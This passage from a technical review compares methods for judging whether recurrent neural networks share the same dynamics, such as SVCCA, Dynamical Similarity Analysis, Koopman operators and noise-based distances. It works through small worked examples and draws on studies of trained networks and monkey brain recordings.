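Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the fixed-point structure often appears universal across architectures. The integration task supports this least, since the graphs themselves grouped by activation function. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also reports that the activation function influences the configuration of fixed points and the geometry of trajectories.

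The integration networks also differed in how many modes they used. Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes from the linear approximation one at a time, starting with those that decay fastest, and checked whether the approximation could still integrate. Vanilla networks needed a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1. Gated networks spread the total over several modes and had many more eigenvalues near 1. The survey treats this as the same strategy in more dimensions, which fairly describes how the total accumulates. But disturbances along the extra modes also decay slowly, so a gated network could retain some disturbances that a vanilla network would quickly lose.

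The method also excluded some of the networks most likely to differ from the rest. Tables of probabilities can only be compared if they are the same size, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network that didn't have the most common number of fixed points. This removed less than 10% of the population, which could still be more than 200 of the 2,880 flip-flop networks. Their result therefore applies only to networks with the usual number of fixed points. Tamura and Tanaka's three-bit networks had the right corners but few of the expected saddles, which suggests that this restriction matters.

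A study that varied the training method supports the claim better. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, trained 1,920 networks with four learning rules. Two of the rules could handle more than two contexts in the integration task: backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error, and a genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks with small random changes. McMahan and colleagues raised the number of contexts from two to six and used a silhouette score to measure how far apart the two groups of networks were. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are well separated. It rose from 0.10 to 0.44 for SVCCA distances but stayed within 0.03 of zero for attractor structure.

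This is the same pattern as in the 2019 survey, and it became stronger as the task got harder. The training data mattered more than the learning rule. On a simpler task, judging whether a single noisy signal is positive or negative on average, networks trained with different amounts of input noise developed different attractors, but McMahan and colleagues found that this effect shrank as the task became more complex.

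### One task, several solutions

Other tasks produce much more variety. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks. In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after a delay equal to the gap between them. Some networks followed the same trajectory during both intervals, while others moved to a different region of state space for the second. In delayed discrimination, which requires comparing the sizes of two pulses, some networks held the first size at a slow point and others in an oscillation. These differences appeared even between networks with identical training settings.

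Fixed points cannot fully describe a network that keeps time, because its state has to keep moving. Turner and colleagues instead ran each network for long periods, with and without inputs, and merged states that gave the same output and had the same past and future under each input. The merged states form a graph, and four such graphs accounted for 93% of the interval-reproduction networks.

Inputs outside the training range often revealed the differences. For example, when the gap between the two pulses was longer than in training, some networks produced their output before the second pulse arrived. The variety is therefore unlikely to be only a difference in coordinates.

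Turner and colleagues didn't test SVCCA, but they did train a classifier to predict a network's graph from features of its activity on normal trials, such as how the activity in one stage of a trial relates to that in another. The classifier did better than chance, but it mixed up two types of network that behave similarly during a trial and differ only after the output pulse.

They also tried context-dependent integration and found that networks differed only in degree. They conjecture that their results contrast with the 2019 survey's because the survey's tasks require an informative output at every step, while their own require one only at the end of the trial. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* (Murray, 2025) provides an example that fits this conjecture. Murray trained 90 networks to receive three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and report whether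 their sum was a multiple of three. Only the last three of the 50 steps counted towards the error. Some networks stored the running remainder in the timing of an oscillation, and others moved between fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line.

The experiments by McMahan and colleagues fit the conjecture less well. Their integration networks only had to produce zero at the start and an answer at the end, yet attractor structure didn't depend on the learning rule. The timing of the required output may be one factor, but it can't be the only one. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for a single task and loss function, and warns against drawing conclusions from one training run.

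Huang and colleagues measured how widely solutions vary instead of sorting them into types. They used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a linear update operator to each network's activity and measures how far apart two operators remain after the rotation that best aligns them. To see how much distance arises by chance, they compared two halves of the recordings from a single network, which gave values of 0.011 to 0.013 for the simplest flip-flop task. Across tasks, the distances between separately trained networks were about ten times the chance level.

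This is consistent with the flip-flop graphs from 2019, because those graphs ignore speed. Two networks can have the same graph even if one settles into its memories much faster than the other. A DSA distance above chance also doesn't have to mean that the mechanisms differ. DSA could separate even the angle-tracking pair, because the phase of cos 2a advances by 2s per step and the phase of cos 3a by 3s.

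Huang and colleagues then varied four factors. DSA distances shrank when the task was more complex, when training changed the network's internal features more, when the network was larger, and when a penalty favoured simpler weights. SVCCA distances did not follow these trends consistently. Huang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to SVCCA not measuring how one state leads to the next.

That may be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure was tracking the computation. Behaviour on longer trials only partly supports DSA. More complex tasks made the networks more alike both by DSA and in their errors on longer trials. Stronger feature learning also made them more alike by DSA, but it made their errors on longer trials vary more.

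SVCCA's averaging of canonical correlations causes a further problem. Each output is a weighted sum of the units, so two networks that both perform a task well must have a near-perfect canonical correlation for each independent output, provided the variance cut keeps that output. Adding channels to a flip-flop task adds such correlations and changes how many directions the average includes. The score can therefore change with the task even if the rest of the activity is as similar as before.

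### Making a network find another solution

Static and dynamical measures agree much better in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025). Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard tanh networks with the same architecture for each of three tasks: context-dependent integration, the three-bit flip-flop, and holding an angle in memory. They used ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. They compared the networks by linear predictivity, the share of one network's activity that weighted sums of the other's units can reproduce.

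The standard networks predicted one another perfectly on the flip-flop task and almost perfectly on integration, where predictions were slightly worse between networks that started from different weight scales. SVCCA separated networks on both tasks in the 2019 survey, but here the architecture and activation function were fixed. This suggests that much of the separation in the survey came from those design choices rather than from different ways of solving the task. However, linear predictivity gives more weight to high-variance directions than SVCCA does, so a mismatch in low-variance directions would affect it less.

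Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks to do the same tasks, but penalized them if their activity could predict a standard network's. They excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, which any successful network has to match. The penalty worked, and the new networks did not use the usual attractors. One flip-flop network had no stable fixed points at its memories and relied on oscillations around unstable ones. The integration networks also used oscillations instead of line attractors, and in the angle-memory task a rotating pattern replaced the usual ring of fixed points.

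Low linear predictivity was expected because training directly penalised it. The independent evidence comes from the fixed points and from DSA, which put the penalised networks much further from the standard ones than the standard ones were from each other. One penalised network also performed moderately better than the standard ones on integration and the flip-flop when noise was high. Another did much better on the hardest trials of the angle task but worse on those with little to remember.

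The penalty had to run in one direction, because otherwise a network could keep the standard solution in one part of its activity and fill the rest with task-irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan show that this can push CKA arbitrarily close to zero, even though the network still solves the task in the same way. They note that CCA avoids the problem.

SVCCA can give a low score to networks with the same dynamics, because its variance cut can remove a shared solution just as it can remove a low-variance memory. If one network's irrelevant activity is large enough to push the solution below the cut, and is unrelated to the other network's activity, the score is close to zero.

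Even for the flip-flop, these experiments weaken the idea that a task has only one workable solution. The usual solution is the one ordinary training finds. In their 2026 work on memory, Qian and Pehlevan varied the balance between penalties on weights and on activity. When the weight penalty was relatively strong, nonlinear networks stored a binary memory in stable fixed points. When the relative weight penalty fell below a critical value, those solutions disappeared, and the networks instead used brief bursts of activity timed to the readout.

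### When is a low score a real finding?

For the angle-tracking pair, 0.5 accurately measures what the two networks share linearly, though it is a poor measure of their shared dynamics. Linear differences can matter to a later circuit that reads the network. If that circuit must respond near 0° and 180° but not near 90° and 270°, with the first network it only has to apply a threshold to cos 2a.

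In the second network, no weighted sum of the units can be above a threshold at 0° and 180° and below it at 90° and 270°. Every unit changes sign when the angle advances by 180°, so any weighted sum does too. The threshold would therefore have to be negative for the sum to exceed it at both 0° and 180°, but positive for the sum to stay below it at both 90° and 270°.

Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 networks differ in a similar way. In the standard integration networks, a linear decoder could identify the relevant stream. In one of the penalised networks, the decoder had to be nonlinear to reach similar accuracy. A neuroscientist asking what information a downstream brain area could easily extract should treat this as a real difference, regardless of the networks' fixed points.

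Geometry can also provide evidence about architecture. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that matching a property to a brain recording can help identify the circuit's architecture only if that property varies between architectures. SVCCA's sensitivity to the activation function is useful for that purpose. The untrained control is still needed, since a good match might reflect only the inputs and the type of unit.

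Some geometric differences affect how networks function but are hard for SVCCA to detect. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* distinguishes aligned networks, whose largest activity lies along the output directions, from oblique networks, whose largest activity lies mostly in other directions. Oblique networks suppress noise in their output directions and are more robust to disturbances along them. But whitening removes differences in scale, so SVCCA would distinguish the two kinds only if the variance cut dropped the output directions or if the networks also differed in some other way.

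Researchers can test whether a mismatch matters to the computation by disturbing the network along the directions that don't match. In the angle-tracking pair, a disturbance to the last two units disappears after one step and never changes the angle. Finding the directions with high variance can't replace this test, because in Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity memory networks, the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output. They found something similar in networks trained to reproduce a signal from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember whether to respond left or right. As they penalized activity more heavily relative to weights, disturbances along directions outside the main task-related ones became more likely to flip the network's choice.

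## Can networks with different dynamics get a high score?

Two networks with different dynamics can get a perfect score if their inputs also differ. Consider two one-unit systems that start at zero. System 1 adds its input to its state, while system 2 halves its state first:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t),  y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + v(t).

If u is 1, 1, 1 and v is 1, 1.5, 2, both systems pass through the states 0, 1, 2, 3. The correlation between their states is 1, and so is the SVCCA score, even though system 1 keeps everything it has accumulated and system 2 loses half of its state at every step.

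The difference appears when we add 1 to each starting state and rerun both systems with the same inputs. System 1 now passes through 1, 2, 3, 4, and system 2 through 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.125. Subtracting the original run removes the effect of the input and leaves a disturbance of 1, 1, 1, 1 in system 1 and 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 in system 2.

A system with any factor a, not just 0.5, will follow any chosen sequence z if its input is v(t) = z(t+1) − a·z(t). For example, inputs of 1, 0, −1 produce 0, 1, 2, 3 even in a system that doubles its state at each step, and so doubles any disturbance too. With many units, a matrix replaces a, and the formula still works if the input can push the state in every direction. Each state in the trajectory is the sum of a contribution from the recurrence and one from the input, so we can't tell from the trajectory alone how much came from each.

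The previous argument that a perfect match implies corresponding update rules doesn't apply here, because it depends on both networks receiving the same inputs. Researchers can arrange that for two artificial networks but usually not for a brain area, because showing an animal and a model the same picture doesn't control what the rest of the brain sends to the recorded neurons.

### Two explanations for one set of recordings

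This ambiguity also arises with real data. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) analysed recordings from two monkeys that watched moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to report either the dots' direction or their colour and ignore the other.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear models to the neurons' average responses in 36 conditions. In one class of models, the recurrent matrix changed with the cue, while the inputs entered in the same way whatever the cue. In the other, the recurrent matrix stayed fixed and the cue changed the strength and direction of the inputs. The two classes fitted the recordings about equally well, and a model in which neither the recurrent matrix nor the inputs could change with the cue fitted them much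 worse.

They also fitted both classes to an artificial RNN whose inputs were known not to change with the cue. Both again fit equally well. The incorrect class showed some signs of fine-tuning, such as a very large number of dimensions, but neither class showed these signs on the monkey data.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues distinguished the two classes of model by simulating pushes to the state along high-variance directions at the start of a trial. Models with changing recurrence strongly amplified several of these pushes for a while, but in models with changing inputs the pushes decayed. This difference held across 100 fitted models of each class. It is still only a prediction about the monkeys' brains, because testing it would require pushing real neurons in the same way.

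### Noise as a natural perturbation

Recordings already contain small disturbances, because a brain area never responds exactly the same way twice. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, use this variability to study recurrence. For each condition and time step, they subtract the average response from the response on each trial, and call the remainder the residual.

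For a linear network with state h(t), an input b(t) that is the same on every trial, and new noise w(t) at each step, the calculation is short. The state and its average m(t) follow

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + b(t) + w(t),  m(t+1) = Am(t) + b(t).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the residual r(t):

r(t+1) = Ar(t) + w(t).

The input has cancelled out, so regressing each residual on the previous one estimates A. In a nonlinear network, A is the Jacobian near the average trajectory. A can change along that trajectory, so Galgali and colleagues estimate a separate matrix for each time and condition.

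Galgali and colleagues tried the method on three models of a perceptual decision, in which a network accumulates noisy evidence for one of two choices. The first has two stable states with a saddle between them, so it amplifies early evidence until it reaches a choice. The second is a line attractor, which keeps a running total of the evidence. The third has a single stable state, so the effect of earlier evidence gradually fades. They chose the inputs so that all three models produced the same average trajectories.

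They then compared the models' flow fields, which assign each state an arrow showing where it moves next. A cosine similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way. With the input included, the similarity was at least 0.94 for every pair of models. For the residual dynamics, it was 0.58 between the line attractor and the single stable state, 0.27 between the line attractor and the two-state model, and 0.02 between the two-state model and the single stable state.

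Galgali and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that judged a visual stimulus and answered with an eye movement. The residual dynamics changed over the trial but were always stable, meaning that deviations from the average trajectory decayed. The average trajectories rotated strongly during eye movements, and the residuals suggested that inputs from other areas drove this rotation. A model that generates the rotation through its own recurrence could therefore match the average trajectories well and still have the wrong mechanism.

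Residuals don't completely isolate local recurrence. Input fluctuations that vary from trial to trial and last for several steps make disturbances in the recorded area appear to last longer. Suppose an upstream unit keeps half of its fluctuation at each step and sends it to a recorded unit that also keeps half. The correlation between successive residuals in the recorded unit is then (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the unit appears to keep 80%. Galgali and colleagues show that upstream rotation can appear in the residuals in the same way. The method also can't locate the fixed points of the recurrent dynamics unless the inputs are known.

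### Three systems with the same averages

Ostrow and colleagues used the same three kinds of system to test DSA, which compares estimates of the update rules. Their two-state system has two coordinates:

dx₁/dt = ax₁³ + bx₁ + u + noise,  dx₂/dt = cx₂ + u + noise.

Here a and c are negative, b is positive, and u is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the condition. With typical parameters, x₁ moves away from zero and settles near 1.2 or −1.2. The other two systems are linear.

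To match the averages, Ostrow and colleagues calculated the average state of a linear system across trials at each step, x̄(t), and chose an input that moved it to the next point on the two-state system's average, ȳ(t+1). Leaving out the noise, the resulting update is

x(t+1) = x(t) + αA(x(t) − x̄(t)) + ȳ(t+1) − x̄(t),

where α is the size of the time step. The term containing A averages to zero across trials, so the average lands on ȳ(t+1) whatever A is. But A still acts on each trial's deviation from the average, so the residuals of the three systems evolve differently.

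They simulated 100 networks of each type, with 200 noisy trajectories per network. The three types were clearly separated on a map of DSA distances, but not on a map of Procrustes distances between the average trajectories. However, DSA used the single trials, while Procrustes used only the averages. The result therefore shows that the single trials contain enough evidence to distinguish the systems, but not how much of DSA's advantage comes from the method rather than the extra data.

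Ostrow and colleagues did not run SVCCA, but the score it would give follows from how they built the test. If the average trajectories are identical, then X = Y. The SVD step keeps the same directions in both matrices, so U_XᵀU_Y is the identity matrix and every canonical correlation is 1.

Averaging 200 trials makes the standard deviation of the noise about 14 times smaller than on a single trial. The remaining noise could still noticeably lower the correlation for x₂, whose average settles near 0.03 or −0.03. But after averaging, x₂ holds only about a thousandth of the variance, so a 99% variance threshold would drop it, and the score from x₁ alone would be close to 1.

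### Why averaging removes the evidence

Running SVCCA on single trials instead of averages doesn't solve the problem. SVCCA needs paired rows, but the noise in the two networks is independent, so trial 37 in the first network has no more in common with trial 37 in the second than with any other trial of the same condition.

Suppose researchers pair the trials anyway, and each network has one unit. Let S be the variance of the average response, which is the same in both networks, and N the variance of the noise in each. The correlation between single trials is S/(S + N), or 0.5 if S = N. Two copies of the same network would also score 0.5, so the low score doesn't show whether the dynamics differ.

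Averaging 200 trials divides the noise variance by 200, which raises the correlation to 0.995. This helps if the aim is to compare the shared response, but it also removes the fluctuations, which were the only record of how each network responds to a disturbance. If we add independent noise to the two systems from the start of this section, their averages are still 0, 1, 2, 3, but a deviation on one trial persists undiminished only in system 1.

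Averages can also suggest the wrong mechanism. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* describes recordings from frontal brain areas in which the average trajectories were roughly straight for the first 330 milliseconds. A line attractor would produce such averages, but individual trials diverged from the line. In the fitted model, inputs drove most of this early movement, and the area's own dynamics became dominant only later in the decision.

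AI image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, give a more visible example. In *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) generated 60 trajectories for each of ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car". Individual trajectories ended in recognisable pictures. But when they averaged the trajectories for each prompt and decoded the averages, the images for different prompts were largely indistinguishable.

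### Would better experiments be enough?

A defender of SVCCA could reply that the data are too limited. With richer inputs, more conditions or deliberate perturbations, networks with different dynamics would visit different states, and a static comparison would detect the difference.

This works well when researchers control the inputs. Suppose the two one-unit systems start at zero and receive the same random inputs, independent from step to step. Across many runs, the correlation between their states is 0.88 after three steps, 0.55 after ten and 0.17 after a hundred. The correlation falls because system 1's state retains a growing number of past inputs that have faded from system 2's. But networks with the same dynamics can also score low, so a low score alone doesn't show that the dynamics differ.

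Adding conditions helps less when the inputs are unknown, because each new condition can bring a new unknown input. The extra conditions narrow the possibilities only if researchers can assume that some inputs are the same across conditions. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues made that assumption for their 36 conditions, and two mechanisms still fitted the data.

Perturbed trials show how the dynamics differ, but including them may lower the SVCCA score only slightly. If we append the perturbed run of each one-unit system to its original run, the first matrix contains 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second contains 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.125. The correlation falls only from 1 to 0.97, because most of the variance still comes from the trajectory that both systems share.

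The difference is clearer if researchers first subtract the original run from the disturbed one. With disturbances of both 1 and −1, the correlation over all four time steps is then 0.81. But if researchers apply disturbances of many sizes and compare only the states two steps later, the correlation is 1 again, because system 1 still has all of each disturbance and system 2 has a quarter of it. To find out which system forgets, researchers have to compare the size of a disturbance at different times within the same network.

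That experiment is easy with an artificial network because researchers can copy a hidden state, displace it and run both versions forward on the same inputs. The displacement can also reach states that ordinary trials rarely visit. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) simulated systems with two stable states and found that passive observation mainly constrains the dynamics near those states. Pulses of varying size and timing also revealed the region between them, where the system switches, and how strongly each system responds to input. If two systems differ only in that response, researchers can't distinguish them by observing their activity without input.

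### Comparing the noise itself

Some geometric measures use the noise instead of averaging it away. Duong and colleagues proposed the stochastic shape distance for noisy responses to static inputs. In the form that Nejatbakhsh and colleagues use, it looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

Σₜ [(2 − α)‖m_x(t) − Qm_y(t)‖² + αB²(P_x(t), QP_y(t)Qᵀ)].

Here m(t) is the average state at step t, P(t) is the covariance of the trials around it, and B measures how much two covariances differ. For a single unit, B is the difference between the two standard deviations. The weight α runs from 0, which gives Procrustes distance on the averages, to 2, which uses only the covariances. The measure compares the spread of the trials, so you don't need to pair individual trials between networks.

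Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, applied this approach to networks that change over time. In two examples, it separated recurrent from external contributions. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues explain why this is possible. In a linear network, the covariance follows

P(t) = AP(t−1)Aᵀ + Σ(t)Σ(t)ᵀ,

where Σ(t) determines the size and shape of the new noise. The input b(t) doesn't appear, so tuning it can't hide a difference in recurrence. If we add noise of variance 1 at each step to the two systems from the start of this section, the variance grows to 1, 2 and 3 in system 1, but only to 1, 1.25 and 1.31 in system 2.

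This relies on the networks having the same noise. If the noise added to system 2 at each step instead has variances of 1, 1.75 and 2.5, the system's total variance is also 1, 2 and 3. Both the averages and the variances then match at every step, so the stochastic shape distance is zero. Changing the noise can't make every pair of systems match, though. A system that doubles its state would turn a variance of 1 into at least 4 at the next step, and adding noise can't reduce that to 2.

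Nejatbakhsh and colleagues did the same with the three decision systems, tuning both the inputs and the noise until the averages and covariances matched. The stochastic shape distance could no longer separate them. It also failed to separate five one-unit processes that kept between 10% and 90% of their state at each step, with the noise adjusted so that all five had the same variance. DSA separated the systems in both tests, although its success with the decision systems depended on its settings.

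The stochastic shape distance is still a static comparison. It adds up a separate term for each time step, so reordering the steps in the same way in both networks doesn't change the distance. It leaves out how a trial's deviation at one step relates to its deviation at a later step. In the two matched systems, the correlation between the first and third states after the start is 0.58 for system 1 and 0.14 for system 2.

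Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose a distance that includes these relations, called causal optimal transport. The method describes each network by its average trajectory and the covariances between all units at all pairs of times. It then models each network's trials as generated from a stream of random numbers, with a new batch at every step, and uses the same stream for both networks. It can rotate each batch to improve the match, but it can't move noise from one time to another. The distance depends on how far apart the trajectories remain after this matching.

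For the two matched systems, this representation gives the same result as the perturbation experiment. A random push of size 1 at the first step adds 1, 1 and 1 to the states of system 1 over three steps, and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to those of system 2. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also matched the averages and covariances of the three decision systems, and causal optimal transport still distinguished them.

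This distance needs much more data than a comparison of averages. With 50 units and 100 time steps, the covariance matrix is 5,000 by 5,000, and estimating it can take more trials than an experiment provides. The distance also uses only averages and covariances, so it can miss differences between networks whose noise isn't Gaussian.

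## How can the dynamics themselves be compared?

Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) estimates each network's update rule from recordings and compares the two estimates. Another method, DFORM, starts from the networks' equations and searches for a change of coordinates that turns one rule into the other. Both comparisons are difficult because the rules are nonlinear, and the change of coordinates that relates them often is too. DSA addresses this by replacing each nonlinear rule with a linear one that acts on more variables.

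### A linear rule for a nonlinear system

The idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who proposed in 1931 to follow functions of a system's state instead of the state itself. Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). Each step multiplies x by 0.5 and x² by 0.25. The Koopman operator K describes such changes for every function at once. It turns a function g into a new function, whose value now is the value g will have one step later:

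(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

In this system K turns x into 0.5x, x² into 0.25x², and 3x + x² into 1.5x + 0.25x². Advancing a sum gives the same result as advancing each term and then adding. This is true for any F, so K is linear even when F is not.

The eigenfunctions of K are the functions that K only rescales, and their eigenvalues are the scaling factors. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) shows that multiplying two eigenfunctions gives another eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs. So x³ has the eigenvalue 0.125, x⁴ has 0.0625, and higher powers give infinitely many more, even though the system has only one variable.

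The benefit appears with nonlinear systems. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.5x(t)². Because of the x(t)² term, no 2-by-2 matrix can advance x and y. But if we treat x² as a third variable, each step multiplies it by 0.81, and a 3-by-3 matrix advances all three variables exactly. Brunton and colleagues work through a continuous-time system of this kind. Most nonlinear systems have no such short list of variables, so a finite matrix can only approximate K.

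The extra variables also help describe a flip-flop network linearly. A linear rule on the network's state alone can't hold eight separate memories, because if it leaves two states unchanged, it also leaves every state on the line between them unchanged. Brunton and colleagues make the same point about a system with three fixed points. In the one-unit flip-flop with no input, the function that is 1 when the state is positive and −1 when it is negative keeps the same value over time, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. The linear rule for this function would also hold a value of 0.5 forever, but no state of the network has that value. A finite matrix has to approximate the abrupt step between −1 and 1 with the functions available to it, so the choice of functions matters.

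Koopman operators are useful for comparing networks because conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues, as Ostrow and colleagues prove. The relabelling of states that links two conjugate networks turns every function of one network's state into a function of the other's, and the two functions change over time in the same way. A nonlinear relabelling can reduce an SVCCA score to zero, but it does not change these eigenvalues.

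### Estimating the operator from recordings

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard way to estimate a finite operator from data. It pairs each recorded state with the next one and finds the matrix A that minimises the total squared prediction error,

Σₜ ‖h(t+1) − A h(t)‖².

Unlike SVCCA, DMD depends on which state follows which. In the earlier shuffling example, DMD recovers network A's quarter turn exactly from the original order. From the shuffled order, the best-fitting matrix sends (1,0) to (−0.5, −0.5), which is not one of the four states.

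Recorded activations alone often don't make good variables for a linear rule. Suppose we record a single unit that follows cos(18°·t), one full turn every twenty steps. When its value is 0.5 it could be rising or falling, so the present value doesn't determine the next. The best single factor is 0.95, which would mean that the signal decays to about a third over one turn. In fact it doesn't decay at all. Adding the previous value solves the problem, because

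x(t+1) = 1.902x(t) − x(t−1)

holds exactly. The matrix that advances the pair (x(t), x(t−1)) has two eigenvalues of size 1 with angles of ±18 degrees, which is the correct rotation.

This is a delay embedding. With constant input, every entry in the stack is a function of the oldest state. If g gives a unit's activation in that state, the later entries are Kg, K²g and so on. The stack therefore supplies nonlinear functions of the state without anyone choosing them. Moving forward one step shifts each entry by one place, so only the newest has to be predicted.

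A theorem by Floris Takens also shows that, with enough delays, the stack can reconstruct the full state from only some of the variables. This matters for brain recordings, which miss most neurons. *On the Spectral Equivalence of Koopman Operators through Delay Embedding* (2017) proves that the Koopman operators of the original system and its reconstruction are spectrally equivalent. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) shows that, for certain systems, a restricted set of delay variables is an optimal finite basis for the operator, and that the exact operator in those variables agrees with what DMD computes.

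Fluctuations inside the network improve the estimate, as they did with the three decision systems, but measurement noise biases it. Suppose a unit holds a different value on each trial without any loss, and the recording adds noise with a tenth of the variance of those values. Regressing each measurement on the previous one gives a factor of 1/1.1, or 0.91, so a perfect memory appears to lose 9% at every step. More trials would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Brunton and colleagues describe this bias as a general problem for DMD and list several corrected versions of the algorithm.

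### DSA step by step

DSA combines these tools with a modified Procrustes distance:

1. Stack the delays. Each row contains the activity of all n units at one step and at the preceding ones, so p time points give np numbers per row.
2. Reduce to rank r. A singular value decomposition finds the r directions with the most variance, and rescaling gives each of them the same variance.
3. Fit an r-by-r matrix A, so that the reduced state at the next step is approximately A times the present one.
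4. Compare the matrices of the two networks by finding the orthogonal matrix C (a rotation or reflection) that brings them closest together:

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, as in the CKA formula. DSA fits each network separately, so unlike SVCCA it doesn't need matching rows. The networks can have different numbers of units and trials, as long as both fits use the same r.

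The rescaling in step 2 is the same whitening that CCA uses. If two networks differ only by an invertible linear mixing of their units, and the reduction keeps the same subspace in both, whitening leaves only a rotation or reflection between them, which C can undo. Whitening doesn't hide decay here, because present and next states share coordinates.

C has to appear on both sides of A₂. Consider a network that keeps its first coordinate and halves its second, and let C be a quarter turn:

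A = [1 0; 0 0.5], C = [0 −1; 1 0].

Multiplying by C on the left alone gives CA = [0 −0.5; 1 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. Applying this matrix twice multiplies every state by −0.5, so the memory is lost. Multiplying by C on the left and C⁻¹ on the right gives CAC⁻¹ = [0.5 0; 0 1], which halves the first coordinate and keeps the second, so the memory is preserved in a different direction. This works because C rotates the state at the end of each step and C⁻¹ accounts for the same rotation at the start. In a continuous-time example from Ostrow and colleagues, a one-sided rotation turns a stable line attractor into an unstable one.

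If both matrices are normal, meaning that their modes are perpendicular, the distance depends only on their eigenvalues. Ostrow and colleagues show that computing it then amounts to pairing the two networks' eigenvalues to minimize the total squared distance within pairs.

The DSA distance can depend on the angles between modes as well as on the eigenvalues. The matrices [0.5 0; 0 0.5] and [0.5 2; 0 0.5] have the same eigenvalues, but the second can briefly amplify a signal before it decays, as the low-activity memory networks do. No rotation changes the first matrix, so the DSA distance between the two is 2. Ostrow and colleagues suggest allowing any invertible change of coordinates, rather than only rotations and reflections, if the only question is whether two systems are conjugate. Rescaling one coordinate could then shrink the 2 to almost nothing, and the distance would no longer reflect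 the amplification.

Finding the best C is a nonconvex problem, so a search can stop at a suboptimal solution. Ostrow and colleagues use gradient descent and report that the distance levels off after about 200 iterations. A search that stops too early makes two networks look more different than they are.

Studies often report the angle between the two networks' dynamics matrices, from 0 to π, instead of the Frobenius distance. The angle ignores the matrices' overall size. If one network halves every disturbance and another doubles it, the angle between them is zero, because one matrix is four times the other. The angle is therefore a poor measure for comparing how fast networks forget.

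Ostrow and colleagues describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate. That holds for the full Koopman operators, but DSA estimates only the part visible in the recorded units and their delays. The two angle-tracking networks are conjugate, and each full operator includes rotations by every multiple of the step s. But the recordings contain only the rotations by s and 2s in one network, and by s and 3s in the other. Adding delays doesn't recover the missing rotations, because delaying a cosine doesn't change its frequency. With s at 18 degrees, DSA gives a Frobenius distance of 0.44 and an angle of 0.22 between the two networks. Godara and colleagues have since proposed a comparison based on conjugacy itself.

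### Tests on networks with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues ran an ablation study on two networks that generate sine waves, a GRU and a vanilla network. They compared the networks using Procrustes distance on the trajectories, Procrustes distance after delay embedding, DSA without delays, and full DSA. Only full DSA rated the two as highly similar, so neither the delays nor the fitted operator was enough alone. Comparing only the frequencies in the activity also failed to show high similarity, giving a distance of 1.41 on a scale from 0 to π. However, the study used only one pair of networks, and a measure that rated every pair as similar would have done just as well.

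The flip-flop test was much larger. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units each, varying the architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed. They reduced each network's activity to ten dimensions, then fitted operators with 75 delays and a rank of 100. Each stacked row therefore had 750 numbers before the second reduction.

The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function under Procrustes distance, much as they had under SVCCA in the 2019 survey. Under DSA they mixed, with distances close to zero. A linear classifier could predict architecture and activation function with high accuracy from the Procrustes distances, but did little better than chance from the DSA distances.

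This is good evidence that DSA discounts geometric differences caused by architecture. It is weaker evidence that the networks have identical dynamics, because Ostrow and colleagues based that claim on the fixed-point graphs in the 2019 survey, which ignore speed. The initial reduction to ten dimensions can also discard a low-variance memory, as SVCCA's variance cut can. Delay embedding could recover the memory if the memory influences the remaining activity, but not if it affects only the output.

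To change geometry without changing dynamics, Ostrow and colleagues simulated ring attractor networks of 100 to 250 neurons. A bump of activity travelled around the ring at a roughly constant speed. They then passed the saved activity s through the function

r = 1/(1 + exp(−βs)),

with β between 0.1 and 4. This happened after the simulation, so the underlying dynamics were exactly the same each time. At small β the ring is almost flat, with 99% of its variance in two dimensions. At large β it bends into many more, and those two dimensions hold less than half of the variance.

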